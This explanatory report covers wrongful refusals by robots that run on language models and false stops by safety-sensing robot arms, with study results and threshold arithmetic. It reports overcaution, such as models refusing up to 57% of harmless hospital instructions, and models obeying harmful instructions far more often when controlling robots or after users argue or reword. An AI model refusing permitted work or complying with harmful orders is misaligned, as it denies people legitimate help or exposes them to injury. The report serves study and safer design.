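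Researchers could test whether frequent requests put people off using a robot even when every request is justified. They would give two groups of supervisors the same robots for several months, with one group receiving twice as many requests, and record how often each group answered, muted the alerts, or left a robot in its charging bay and did the job by hand. If the group with more requests gave up on its robots sooner, false alarms couldn't be the reason.

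## Wrongful refusals by robots that run on language models

A robot that runs on a language model can refuse a harmless instruction because the model misunderstands it. Most models rarely do this in tests, but a few refuse a third or more of harmless instructions. Models also follow harmful instructions, and some do so far more readily when they control a robot than when they answer in a chat window.

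### How a refusal comes about

In the health attendant tests by Nakao and Takemoto, the model answers an instruction, such as a request to bring a patient water, with a short command in a fixed format. The command names one of the robot's skills and the object or place to use it on. After the robot's software reports that the step is done, the model chooses the next skill, and they repeat this until the job is finished. If the model writes that it can't help instead of giving a command, the robot doesn't move.

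Refusals can also come from software outside the model. Some robots have a separate filter, often called a guardrail, that checks each proposed action and blocks any it rates as dangerous. Companies that sell access to large models also run their own filters, and Alt counts an answer blocked by one of these as a refusal. All these kinds of refusal may look the same to the user, but each needs a different remedy.

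Wording can affect these models' refusals more than it should, because developers have trained and tested the refusals mostly on text. "Make a salad" sounds harmless, but the plan for it includes picking up a knife and cutting something. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a filter designed for chatbots, wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless tasks when it ran before the robot had a plan and 18.4% when it checked the plan. The suggested reason is that a detailed plan contains many verbs that sound more harmful out of context.

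The same weakness can lead models to accept harmful instructions. In Nakao and Takemoto's tests, models refused instructions for overt destruction or theft more reliably than instructions to delay an emergency response or change a medical device's settings, which can sound like ordinary clinical orders.

### Arguing with a refusal

A scanner that stops an arm because of dust on its lens will keep stopping it until somebody cleans the lens. If a robot that runs on a language model refuses a request, the user can explain, reword the request or insist. This is an advantage when the refusal is wrong. If the robot refuses a request involving a knife, for example, telling it that the knife is for cutting bread may be enough, without changing any settings.

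Arguing also works when the refusal is right. Alt's scripted operators gave no new information about the hazard, yet the models gave way about twice as often when they controlled a robot as they did in chat. The operators argued only about hazardous tasks, so the tests don't show how often arguing reverses a wrongful refusal. If it usually does, users may come to argue with every refusal, including the correct ones. Rewording has a similar drawback, because someone who has learned which words set off a refusal may also leave them out of a dangerous request, perhaps without realising that it is dangerous.

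### Seventy-two models in a simulated hospital room

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, and on a harmless rewrite of each one. Another language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the harmless versions and judged all the responses. It recorded a violation if a response broke any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The study counted only outright refusals as over-refusal, not needless requests for confirmation.

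On average, the models committed violations on 54.4% of the harmful instructions, with rates ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. They refused an average of 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Of the models, 44 refused less than 10% of the harmless instructions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, refused 57.0%.

Even the average rate would be a nuisance on a hospital ward. Staff who gave the robot 50 harmless instructions a day would get about six wrongful refusals. If one instruction in 1,000 were harmful, and the robot refused 45.6% of the harmful ones (counting every case without a violation as a refusal), only about one refusal in 260 would be correct.

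The rate of wrongful refusals may be higher for harmless requests that sound alarming. The rewriting replaced each harmful verb with an acceptable one, so many of the harmless instructions probably no longer sounded dangerous. A harder test would keep the verb and change the situation, for example by asking the robot to cut up a patient's toast.

The tests also involved no physical robot, since software simply confirmed each command. The models were somewhat older ones, released between January 2024 and April 2026, and nearly all ran with extended reasoning switched off.

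### Is caution a single dial?

Across all 72 models, Nakao and Takemoto found no significant correlation between how often a model obeyed harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones (−0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1). But among the seven Claude models (−0.89) and the seven Gemini models (−0.82), those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Both results make sense if models differ in how cautious they are and in how well they tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. Suppose a model obeys 20% of harmful instructions and refuses 20% of harmless ones. In the simple version of signal detection theory, making it cautious enough to obey only 5% of harmful instructions would raise wrongful refusals to 48%. A model that separates the two much better (a d′ of 3 instead of 1.7) could obey 5% of harmful instructions while refusing only 9% of harmless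 ones. Such differences can hide the trade-off across 72 models of very different ability. Models from one family are probably more alike in ability, so the trade-off is easier to see among them.

The evidence for this is thin, though. It comes from only seven models, and Nakao and Takemoto analysed the families separately only after noticing a pattern in these two. Most of the models also had over-refusal rates below 10%, and with so little variation an overall correlation would be hard to detect.

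### Adding a safety rule to the prompt

Nakao and Takemoto tried to make the 17 models with violation rates above 80% more cautious by adding a reminder to their instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Over-refusal rose in nine models, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

After the reminder, over-refusal in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. None of the 17 models had a violation rate below 71.9% after the reminder, so MedGemma refused nearly every harmless instruction while still committing violations on most of the harmful ones. A general increase in caution wouldn't produce this result, because a model cautious enough to refuse almost everything harmless should also refuse almost everything harmful.

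Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested a stronger rule on three models that planned how hard a robot should push, twist or grip. They added Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and told the models to stop if an answer might break it. The helpful tasks included massaging a neck and holding a swollen wrist to check it for fractures.

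| Share of requests for which the models planned a force | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pushes and twists | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful pushes and twists | 50% | 38% |
| Harmful grips | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grips | 91% | 45% |

The models differed widely on gripping, which the averages don't show. With the rule, GPT-4.1 Mini still planned every helpful grip and at most about 5% of the harmful ones, since the average across three models was 1.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 99% of helpful grips to 35%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 73% to none, and it had planned no harmful grips without the rule, so the rule stopped only helpful ones. Anyone who adds such a rule needs to test it on the particular model, with both harmless and harmful requests.

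Some of these refusals may not have been wrongful. Xie and colleagues counted a push or twist as helpful if its force was above a set value, and a grip if it used any force, without checking whether the action would have helped anyone. The helpful tasks also included setting a dislocated wrist, which a robot should perhaps refuse if it might do it badly.

### Results that depend on the test

Alt's November 2026 tests included much newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The safest models showed signs of overcaution in harmless versions of the tasks, so the problem hasn't disappeared. But Alt counts stopping to ask as well as refusing, so the results aren't directly comparable with Nakao and Takemoto's 11.9%.

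Alt set up one laboratory task, the transfer of a bacterial culture, to end in a spill. The two GPT models declined the transfer in all 40 runs in which they controlled the robot step by step. Judged by the outcome, these refusals were right, even though the job looked routine and the models couldn't have known about the spill.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, found no over-refusal. They gave 13 older models about 400 household instructions that contained a hidden hazard but could be carried out safely, such as heating food still wrapped in foil. The models accepted every one, but they often failed to plan the task safely. Even the best of them, OpenAI's o1, produced a successful plan only 44.75% of the time, and its most common failure was leaving out a necessary step.

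Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, apparently in the same version. It accepted every household instruction but refused 57% of the harmless hospital ones. A robot maker therefore can't assume that a model's over-refusal rate in one setting will carry over to another.

### Refusing in chat and obeying as a robot

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models the same harmful instructions in text and through a robot. The models refused 73% of the text requests, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on how they controlled it. Six of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials when they set the grippers' positions, and three of them refused 41% of 252 trials when they set the joint angles. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every harmful request in text but none when it controlled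 the real robot.

Alt found a similar gap overall, with unsafe actions rising from 14% in chat to 47% in a robot simulator. But the rise came from three models whose weights anyone can download, while three closed models showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues tested only closed models, so the two studies seem to disagree about them. One possible reason is that Alt's simulated robot has a command for speaking to the operator, which may make it easier for a model to decline. The tasks also differed, and a robot that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the harmful action.

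Sun and colleagues tested only harmful instructions, so they didn't measure wrongful refusals. But the models' reasons for refusing suggest how wrongful refusals could arise. In the task that drew the most refusals, the models refused 69 times before the robot moved, and in 35 of those cases they did so because they were unsure what an object was. The models also seemed to check for danger mainly at the start, since only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had begun moving.

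A robot that refuses jobs when it is unsure what it is looking at may turn down a harmless job with an unfamiliar object, then carry out a dangerous one with a familiar object. Its refusals are often wrong, and its acceptance of a job is poor evidence that the job is safe.

### Filters that try to raise fewer false alarms

A separate filter could in principle fix both errors, but general-purpose models flag far too many harmless scenes when used as filters. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of harmless scenes risky. The paper's own filter, EMBGuard, assesses one proposed action, such as watering a plant, against a picture of the scene. It was trained on about 15,100 examples, nearly half of them harmless. Some harmless examples kept the hazard, such as a power strip under the plant, but changed the action, for instance to moving the strip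 away. Others kept the action but removed the hazard. These examples were meant to teach the filter that watering a plant is dangerous only in certain places.

Choi and colleagues then tested filters step by step on simulated household tasks. They give each filter's accuracy, the share of risky steps it caught and the share of its warnings that were right. Together these figures imply how often it flagged a harmless step, which the last column shows:

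| Filter | Risky steps caught | Warnings that were right | Harmless steps flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, larger version | 71.7% | 25.7% | about 38% |
| EMBGuard, smaller version | 76.7% | 19.1% | about 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 22.2% | about 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2% | 29.1% | about 29% |

The larger EMBGuard raised far fewer false alarms than Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed more risky steps. It was no better at separating risky steps from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 0.9, compared with 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for GPT-5.1. Its lower false-alarm rate is consistent with a higher threshold for flagging steps as risky. Its clearer advantage is that it is small enough to check an action in about 0.7 seconds on a single graphics processor.

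The larger EMBGuard model correctly classified 54.3% of 329 photographs of real scenes. A filter that labeled every scene risky would have scored 54.4%, because 179 of the scenes were risky. People who judged a sample of the photographs got 85.6% right, so filters should be able to do much better.

In a separate test, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* found that a robot completed 61.9% of harmless tasks without any filter. When EMBGuard checked plans from text alone, it flagged 26.8% of these tasks, and the robot completed 45.2%. When it also had the camera image, it flagged 18.1%, and the robot completed 50.7%. But the benchmark links the image to more missed attacks, so part of this improvement also came with a loss of safety.

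### How a robot should say no

Some wrongful refusals will remain, so how the robot words them matters. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot needs an explicit record of the principles behind its decisions, so that it can cite them when explaining a refusal. A nurse who hears that the cup contains another patient's medicine can check the label, instead of having to guess the reason for "I can't help with that."

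An explanation helps only if it is correct. When the larger EMBGuard correctly flagged a photograph as risky, it named the right hazard only 14.6% of the time. Choi and colleagues also gave explanations from several filters to models that plan a robot's actions. The planners chose a suitable remedy 90.4% of the time when the explanation correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong. People may be harder to mislead, but someone who looks for the wrong hazard will probably find nothing and conclude that the refusal was mistaken.

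The tone of a refusal also affects how people judge it. In an online study that Briggs and colleagues describe, 58 people watched videos of a robot refusing requests for a hint in a board game and for a look inside someone else's wallet. The robot either asked whether the person should be making the request or said outright that the request was wrong. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet.

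The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the person who wanted a hint. In earlier tests, people had disagreed widely about whether asking for the hint was acceptable, so this case comes closest to a wrongful refusal. A robot that isn't sure it is right to refuse should probably do so mildly.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate written scenes in which a robot receives a dangerous request. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern for people's safety, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested a safer way. All ten requests were clearly risky, so the study did not test how wrongful refusals affect trust.

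In the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, built with the help of the ratings, simulated users give orders to a simulated robot. A formula raises the users' trust when the robot acts safely or explains a refusal, and lowers it after a safety violation. The formula doesn't lower trust when the robot refuses a harmless request.

In the benchmark, a robot that had learned by trial and error refused 19.2 times per run, and 78% of its refusals were justified. A robot with a simple risk limit refused 10.6 times, and 91% were justified. The trained robot therefore made about four needless refusals per run, compared with about one for the simple robot. The simulated users still trusted the trained robot far more, with an average trust of 0.98 out of 1 compared with 0.26. It also caused far fewer violations, which would explain part of the difference in trust. The benchmark may help developers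 compare ways of training a robot, but it can't show how real people react to over-refusal.

The experiment with the tower of red cans used real people and a real robot, though a hidden person controlled the robot. When the robot objected, nearly everyone who had other towers left sent it to those instead. Those who came back to the red tower usually told the robot again to knock it down, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its refusals. The objections had the same effect with a different type of robot and with typed messages.

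So people don't always insist when a robot refuses, even when the action would hurt nobody. But this robot showed distress instead of warning of danger, and people may have held back out of sympathy. A nurse who needs a robot to fetch a bandage may be less patient, especially the tenth time it refuses.

None of these studies followed people who used a refusing robot in their daily work, so they don't show whether users would later switch off a filter, replace the model with a more obedient one or give up on the robot. Replacing the model could be especially risky. In Nakao and Takemoto's tests, the median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. A hospital that changed models to get rid of wrongful refusals could also lose many justified refusals, and might not notice until somebody gave the robot a harmful instruction.

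## Setting a stop threshold when people react to it

The cost rule for choosing a stop threshold assumes that every stop takes effect. If workers override stops or switch the sensor off, a stricter threshold could detect more hazards and still leave more people hurt. The argument runs as follows:

1. When hazards are rare, a strict threshold makes most stops false.
2. The more stops are false, the fewer stops people heed.
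3. People then heed fewer of the right stops too.
4. Past some point, this costs more safety than the extra detections add.
5. Past that point, more caution makes people less safe.

The claim that most stops are false follows from arithmetic. In the example, 98% of the arm's stops are false at the strict threshold and 80% at the loose one. The argument therefore holds only if people react worse to an arm when 98% of its stops are false than when 80% are.

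The evidence is mixed on whether false stops make people less likely to heed later stops. Students in the simulated chemical plant often ignored unreliable alarms they couldn't check, but checked nearly all of them when they could. Philadelphia nurses seemed to respond more slowly after many needless alarms, but the effect disappeared when a larger study accounted for other causes of delay. US air traffic controllers didn't respond more slowly where more alerts were false. The safeguards that factory workers defeat are mostly ones that get in the way of their work, whether or not they cause false stops. False stops probably do make workers less likely to heed later ones when checking whether a stop is needed is difficult or takes time.

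People also probably don't ignore correct stops as often as false ones. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students accepted 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones. If people disable the sensor, however, they lose the correct stops along with the false ones.

### The break-even calculation

The example arm makes 10,000 movements, 10 of them hazardous. Suppose that heeding a right stop always prevents the harm and overriding it never does. Then

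hazards averted = hazards detected × heeding rate,

where the heeding rate is the share of right stops that workers heed. The strict threshold detects 9.9 hazards and the loose one 9. If workers heed both equally, the strict threshold wins, by 9.9 to 9 if they heed everything and by about 5 to 4.5 if they heed half.

The two thresholds do equally well when the strict arm's heeding rate is 9/9.9, or about 91%, of the loose arm's. Below that, the strict threshold does worse. For example, if workers heed 80% of the loose arm's correct stops, they must heed at least 73% of the strict arm's for the strict threshold to do as well.

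That margin is narrow, and it shrinks further if false stops are counted as a harm. If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, and workers heed every stop of the loose arm, the strict arm loses its advantage once workers ignore more than about 4% of its stops.

A stricter threshold helps as long as it raises the share of hazards the robot detects by a larger factor than it lowers the share of correct stops that workers heed. An arm that already detects 99% of hazards can improve its detection by only about 1%, so almost any further drop in heeding would outweigh the gain. If workers keep heeding a smaller share of correct stops as the threshold gets stricter, there must be a point, which depends on the workers, where tightening it further does more harm than good.

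The same margin applies when workers disable the sensor. If the strict threshold leads them to switch it off for more than one shift in eleven, and the loose threshold never does, the strict threshold averts fewer hazards, however well those workers could have told correct stops from false ones.

### What each result assumes about the workers

Different assumptions about how workers respond give very different results:

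| What workers do | Hazards averted, strict | Hazards averted, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Heed every stop | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Heed exactly the right stops | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Heed a random share of stops, equal to the share that are right | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Check up to 120 stops per shift and override the rest | 2.3 | 9.0 |

With the strict arm, workers who heed every correct stop and no false ones have the same overall heeding rate as workers who heed a random 2% of stops. But they avert 9.9 hazards rather than 0.2, about fifty times as many. Whether people can tell correct stops from false ones therefore matters much more here than the overall heeding rate.

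The assumption that workers heed stops at random also has an implausible consequence. Workers would avert the most hazards, about 5.2, if this arm's threshold were set to detect only about 63% of hazards, with one or two false stops per 10,000 movements. Helping workers check stops would make more sense than deliberately building an arm that misses more than a third of hazards.

The limit of 120 checks is more realistic. It allows ten minutes of checking per shift at five seconds a check, and assumes that a check always finds the hazard. The loose arm makes about 45 stops, so workers can check them all. The strict arm makes about 510, and workers would have to check at least 463 of them to avert as many hazards as with the loose arm. That would take 39 minutes, so workers limited to ten minutes avert fewer hazards with the strict arm even if they don't lose trust in it.

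Workers who can't check might instead weigh the consequences, heeding every stop if its chance of being right exceeds F / (F + M), where F and M are now how bad a false stop and a missed hazard are for the workers themselves. If they treat a missed hazard as more than about 50 times as bad as a false stop, they heed the stops in both arms, and the strict arm does better. If they treat it as less than 4 times as bad, they ignore the stops in both. In between, they heed all of the loose arm's stops and none of the strict arm's, so the loose arm averts 9 hazards and the strict arm averts none.

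A worker on piece rates, who loses money at every stop, might act on a ratio between 4 and 50 even though it sounds low for an injury. This is more likely if somebody else would be injured.

### A stricter threshold that helped

Wickens and Colcombe compared two alert thresholds, and the stricter one did better. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on course to come within three miles. For twelve pilots, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alerts among 80 aircraft. For another twelve, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alerts.

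The pilots with more false alerts were sometimes slower to respond, but they were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (a d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). Their tracking error was also lower (245 versus 274), probably because they trusted that no alert meant no conflict and spent less time watching for traffic. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the better detection, but they suggest that a slower response gave the conflict more time to become clear.

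This is evidence against the idea that extra false alarms always do more harm than good, but it has little bearing on an arm whose alerts are nearly always wrong. The share of correct alerts fell only from 78% to 72%, whereas it falls from 20% to 2% between the loose and strict arms. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution in applying their result to very rare hazards. They also cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

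### How stops differ from alarms

Most of this evidence concerns alarms, which do nothing if people ignore them. A stop gives some protection even if a worker then overrides it without looking. Let s be the share of right stops in which the halt alone prevents the harm. Then

hazards averted = hazards detected × (s + (1 − s) × heeding rate).

If s is one half and workers heed every stop of the loose arm, the strict arm's heeding rate can be 18% lower instead of 9% lower before the strict arm does worse. If s is above about 64%, the strict arm does better even when workers heed stops at random. This difference favours a stricter threshold, but only while the sensor is on.

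The size of s depends on the hazard. A worker who reaches into the arm's path can pull back during the pause, but one whose hand is trapped can't. The tool may also keep running after the arm stops. *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the New South Wales workplace safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, warns that a drill attached to an arm may not stop in an emergency stop if it isn't connected to the arm's safety system.

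False stops also hold up production, which favours a looser threshold. If each stop takes 40 seconds to deal with, as in the gearbox example, the strict arm's 510 stops add more than five and a half hours to a shift of just over eight hours, while the loose arm's stops add half an hour. Few factories would accept the longer delay, so somebody would probably loosen the threshold or switch the sensor off within days.

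Unlike a nurse answering a patient's alarm, the worker may be the person the stop protects. The worker then has a stronger reason to take stops seriously, and often better information. People usually know whether their own hand was in the way, but not whether a colleague is standing behind the arm. Workers will therefore probably be good at recognising correct stops that protect themselves and worse at recognising those that protect others. This favours a cautious threshold mainly where people work alone.

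Some stops are themselves dangerous. The strict arm makes about 464 more stops than the loose one and detects 0.9 more hazards. If more than about one in 500 of those extra stops caused an injury as bad as the ones the extra detections prevent, the strict arm would do more harm than the loose one, even if workers heeded every stop. The injury rate is probably well below that for an arm bolted to a table, but it may not be for a robot that has to keep its balance.

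*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) covers 126 hazardous events involving people and humanoid robots, collected from publications, industry reports and online videos. In 18 (14.3%), the robot fell onto a person. In six (4.8%), the robot stopped or restarted incorrectly, such as by stopping late or overshooting on restart. These are shares of the events collected, so they don't show how often a stop makes a robot fall. Wen argues that force limits, emergency stops and fixed safety zones aren't enough for humanoids, because they walk, recover their balance and can fall with a lot of momentum. A humanoid may need to step back or crouch before it can safely stand still.

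### What the safety standards permit

Current standards require industrial robots to be able to stop, but don't require them to stop whenever someone is near. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 requires a protective stop, an emergency stop and a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee. In September 2026 the EU listed the standards as a recognised way to meet the safety requirements they cover in its Machinery Directive.

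The standards allow people to share a space with a robot if a person guides the arm by hand, the robot monitors its distance from people, or the robot limits its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. The force and pressure limits differ between a body part that the arm clamps and one that it only pushes aside. A slow, light arm within those limits can keep moving when somebody walks past, so it avoids many of the nuisance stops that a distance sensor would cause. Limiting force isn't suitable for every job, because an arm that carries a blade can injure someone with very little force.

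The new standards also require a "normal stop", for use at the end of a shift, for example, which must halt the robot safely without dropping its load. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The requirement seems to be based on the assumption that people will misuse a safety function if it is the only convenient way to do an ordinary task.

The stopping requirements in the summary cover how reliably a robot stops when somebody needs it to. They don't limit how often it may stop unnecessarily, whereas the US rule for automatic emergency braking includes tests for false activation. A manufacturer could therefore meet these requirements with a robot arm that stops needlessly so often that workers find it unbearable.

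These rules don't cover many of the robots discussed so far. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the first part of the standard, excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach. It also excludes hazards from the movement of mobile platforms, which presumably include a walking robot falling over.

### Smaller safety zones

A robot arm can make fewer false stops without a looser safety margin if it calculates more precisely how much room it needs. *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 27 volunteers at the University of Udine in Italy. They walked back and forth along a taped line beside an arm doing a 30-second task. A depth camera tracked them, and the arm stopped when they came too close and resumed by itself once they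 moved away.

The safe distance accounted for how far a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would move while the controller reacted and the arm braked, how far the arm would move in that time, and measurement error.

One method always assumed the longest braking time, 0.40 seconds, and the arm's top speed. Another repeatedly searched a list for the shortest braking time that would work, given how the arm was moving. The third calculated the shortest workable time by optimisation and counted only the arm's braking movement towards the person.

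| Average per session | Fixed zone | Zone from a list of braking times | Optimised zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the safety zone | 1.75 m | about 0.6 m | about 0.47 m |
| Stops | 20.1 | 16.3 | 7.3 |
| Time the arm stood still | 65% | 22% | 16% |
| Time to finish the task | 90.4 s | 42.5 s | 35.5 s |

All three methods follow the ISO rule for separation distance. The optimised zone ignored people whom the arm could not have reached before stopping, which made it more like a better detector than a looser threshold.

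The number of stops was a poor guide to lost time. The first two methods didn't differ consistently in how often the arm stopped, but the task took more than twice as long with the fixed zone. Dividing the average idle time by the average number of stops gives about 3 seconds per stop with the fixed zone and 0.6 seconds with the list method.

A smaller zone also leaves less room for mistakes. Scalera and colleagues assumed that the controller knew the arm's mechanical properties. If someone entered the wrong weight for a part, the arm might take longer to stop than the controller had calculated, and it could reach a person before stopping.

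Better zones won't eliminate stops when people are constantly close to the arm. In another test, volunteers walked around the robot's table, and the arm stopped 28.3 times on average in 45.8 seconds, even with the optimised zone.

The experiment can't show how workers would react to these stops. Scalera and colleagues told the volunteers to keep walking and not let the robot affect them, and didn't ask for their opinions. Nobody had to restart the arm, so there was nothing to override. A worker annoyed by the fixed zone might still switch it off.

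### Slowing before stopping

A robot that slows when people approach can respond to weak evidence of danger without halting. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 16 people built small Lego models beside a robot arm and handed them to it. In one condition the arm kept a constant speed, while in the other it slowed to 80%, 50% or 30% of that speed as the person came closer and moved around them if they were very close.

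Participants reported more comfort, safety and trust, and a lower mental workload, with the arm that slowed down. Its average speed was about a third lower, which Hostettler and colleagues say could reduce productivity. But participants didn't experience a drop in productivity, because the arm collected each model after exactly 35 seconds in both conditions. They also knew in advance what the adaptive arm would do, which may have influenced their ratings. The study compared it with an arm that kept moving at full speed, so it doesn't show whether people prefer an arm that slows down to one that stops.

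For the example arm, slowing looks most useful between the two thresholds. About 464 of the strict arm's stops have risk scores in that range, and only 0.9 of them are right, or about one in 500. The other 45 have scores above the loose threshold, and 9 of those are right. The arm could stop for those 45 and only slow down for the 464. If slowing prevented half of the harm in the middle range and workers heeded every stop, the arm would avert 9.45 hazards with no more stops than at the loose threshold. Slowing 464 times would still reduce production somewhat, but nobody would have to walk over and restart the arm each time.

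Wen proposes a more gradual version for humanoids. The robot would estimate the probability of an accident from how many kinds of warning sign it detects, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso, and how often they recur. As the estimate rose, the robot would move less aggressively. So far Wen has demonstrated this only in a simulated fall.

### Graded warnings

If the arm stops, it could signal to the worker how strong the evidence was. In 1988 Sorkin and two colleagues tested "likelihood alarms", which indicate how probable a danger is. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, these alarms improved people's responses to the alarm task when their main task was difficult, but didn't improve their performance on the main task. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that similar information made people more accurate in a visual search, though the participants had no other task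 to do at the same time.

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a "maybe" level to an alert. Their pilots used both a plain alert and one with the extra level, which was shown in amber or spoken as "traffic traffic" instead of "conflict conflict". Before false alerts increased, the extra level sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard, the opposite of what a designer would want. It also made tracking slightly worse (an average error of 282 instead of 265). The "maybe" alerts covered aircraft passing at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge, so pilots may have had to spend more time on them.

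Graded warnings might suit a robot's stops better, since the arm has already halted and the worker doesn't have to decide quickly. If the strict arm labelled its 45 strongest stops "likely" and the rest "unlikely", a worker with time for 120 checks could check all the likely ones first. Those 45 checks would avert 9 hazards, and using the other 75 on unlikely stops would avert about 0.15 more on average. Without labels, the same 120 checks would avert only 2.3.

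This assumes that workers treat the two labels separately. If they judge the arm as a whole, the hundreds of "unlikely" stops could make them doubt the "likely" ones too. The labels also don't reduce lost production, so slowing down seems a better response to weak evidence than a labeled stop.

### Short delays

A brief delay removes many false alarms from hospital monitors, but a robot arm that waits before stopping for a person needs a larger safety zone. At the walking speed used in the Udine controller, every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres for the person's movement alone. A full second adds 1.6 metres, almost the radius of the fixed zone. A delay meant to filter out dust could therefore cause more stops for people walking past.

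Very short delays may still be worthwhile. The Udine controller checked distances 20 times a second, so waiting for one more reading to confirm the first would add 0.05 seconds, and 8 centimetres to allow for the person's movement. That could remove errors that last only one reading, but not those caused by dust that stays on the lens.

A robot that hasn't started moving can usually wait longer. If a robot that runs on a language model can't clearly identify an object, it can take a few seconds to look from another angle before it refuses. This makes a wrongful refusal less likely and adds little risk, unless the errand is urgent.

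### Easier restarts

Some stops don't need a person to clear them. In a "safety-rated monitored stop", the robot stays still while someone is in the shared space. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, says the main benefit is a quicker restart after the person leaves. SafeWork NSW says such stops can still interrupt other work, and advises against them where many people work in a small space.

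Suppose 450 of the strict arm's 510 stops are for people passing by, and the arm resumes on its own once they leave. Workers then have 60 stops to clear, and checking each for five seconds takes five minutes per shift instead of more than 40. That would remove most of the time pressure that makes people restart an arm without looking.

Automatic restarts are safe only if the sensors cover the whole area, because someone crouching behind a fixture might be out of the scanner's view when the arm starts again. The ISO standard includes a reset function and a restart interlock, which prevents a robot from starting again until the conditions for a restart are met. Where a person has to reset the arm, the button should be where they can see the whole danger area. A display that shows which sensor triggered the stop would also make their check quicker, as long as it doesn't let them skip it.

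### Adjustable and fixed limits

People differ in how much caution they want from a robot. In *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Prabhakar and Billard (2022) argue that a robot that seems reckless will put off cautious users, while one that is too cautious will frustrate others until they stop using it. They propose that users label examples of the robot's behaviour as safe, risky or unsafe. The robot would learn a personal safety limit from these labels, and users could change the labels as they gained experience. The limits that prevent injury would stay in place.

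The proposal includes no experiment, so it gives no evidence that users would keep such a robot longer. It also can't prevent false stops caused by the fixed limits, because users can adjust only the extra caution on top of them.

Letting workers adjust the stop threshold within a fixed limit gives up a little protection, but makes them less likely to disable the sensor. In the example arm, suppose workers can turn off the extra stops between the strict threshold and the loose one, but can't change the loose threshold. If they turn off all the extra stops, the arm detects 9 hazards instead of 9.9. It would detect none if they disabled the sensor because they had no other way to avoid false stops.

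Everyone may choose the loosest setting. Experience is a poor guide to rare hazards, and machine operators in the German study rated bypassed safeguards as much less dangerous than inspectors did. The fixed limit therefore has to be safe enough on its own, because many people may work with no margin beyond it.

A person who works alone beside an arm bears most of the risk of a looser setting, but on a shared production line the same choice also exposes colleagues and visitors. SafeWork NSW recommends locking the controls or protecting them with a password, and logging attempts to gain access. A factory could also make personal settings expire at the end of each shift, so that the next shift doesn't unknowingly work under them. Automatic emergency braking in many cars similarly turns back on the next time the car starts.
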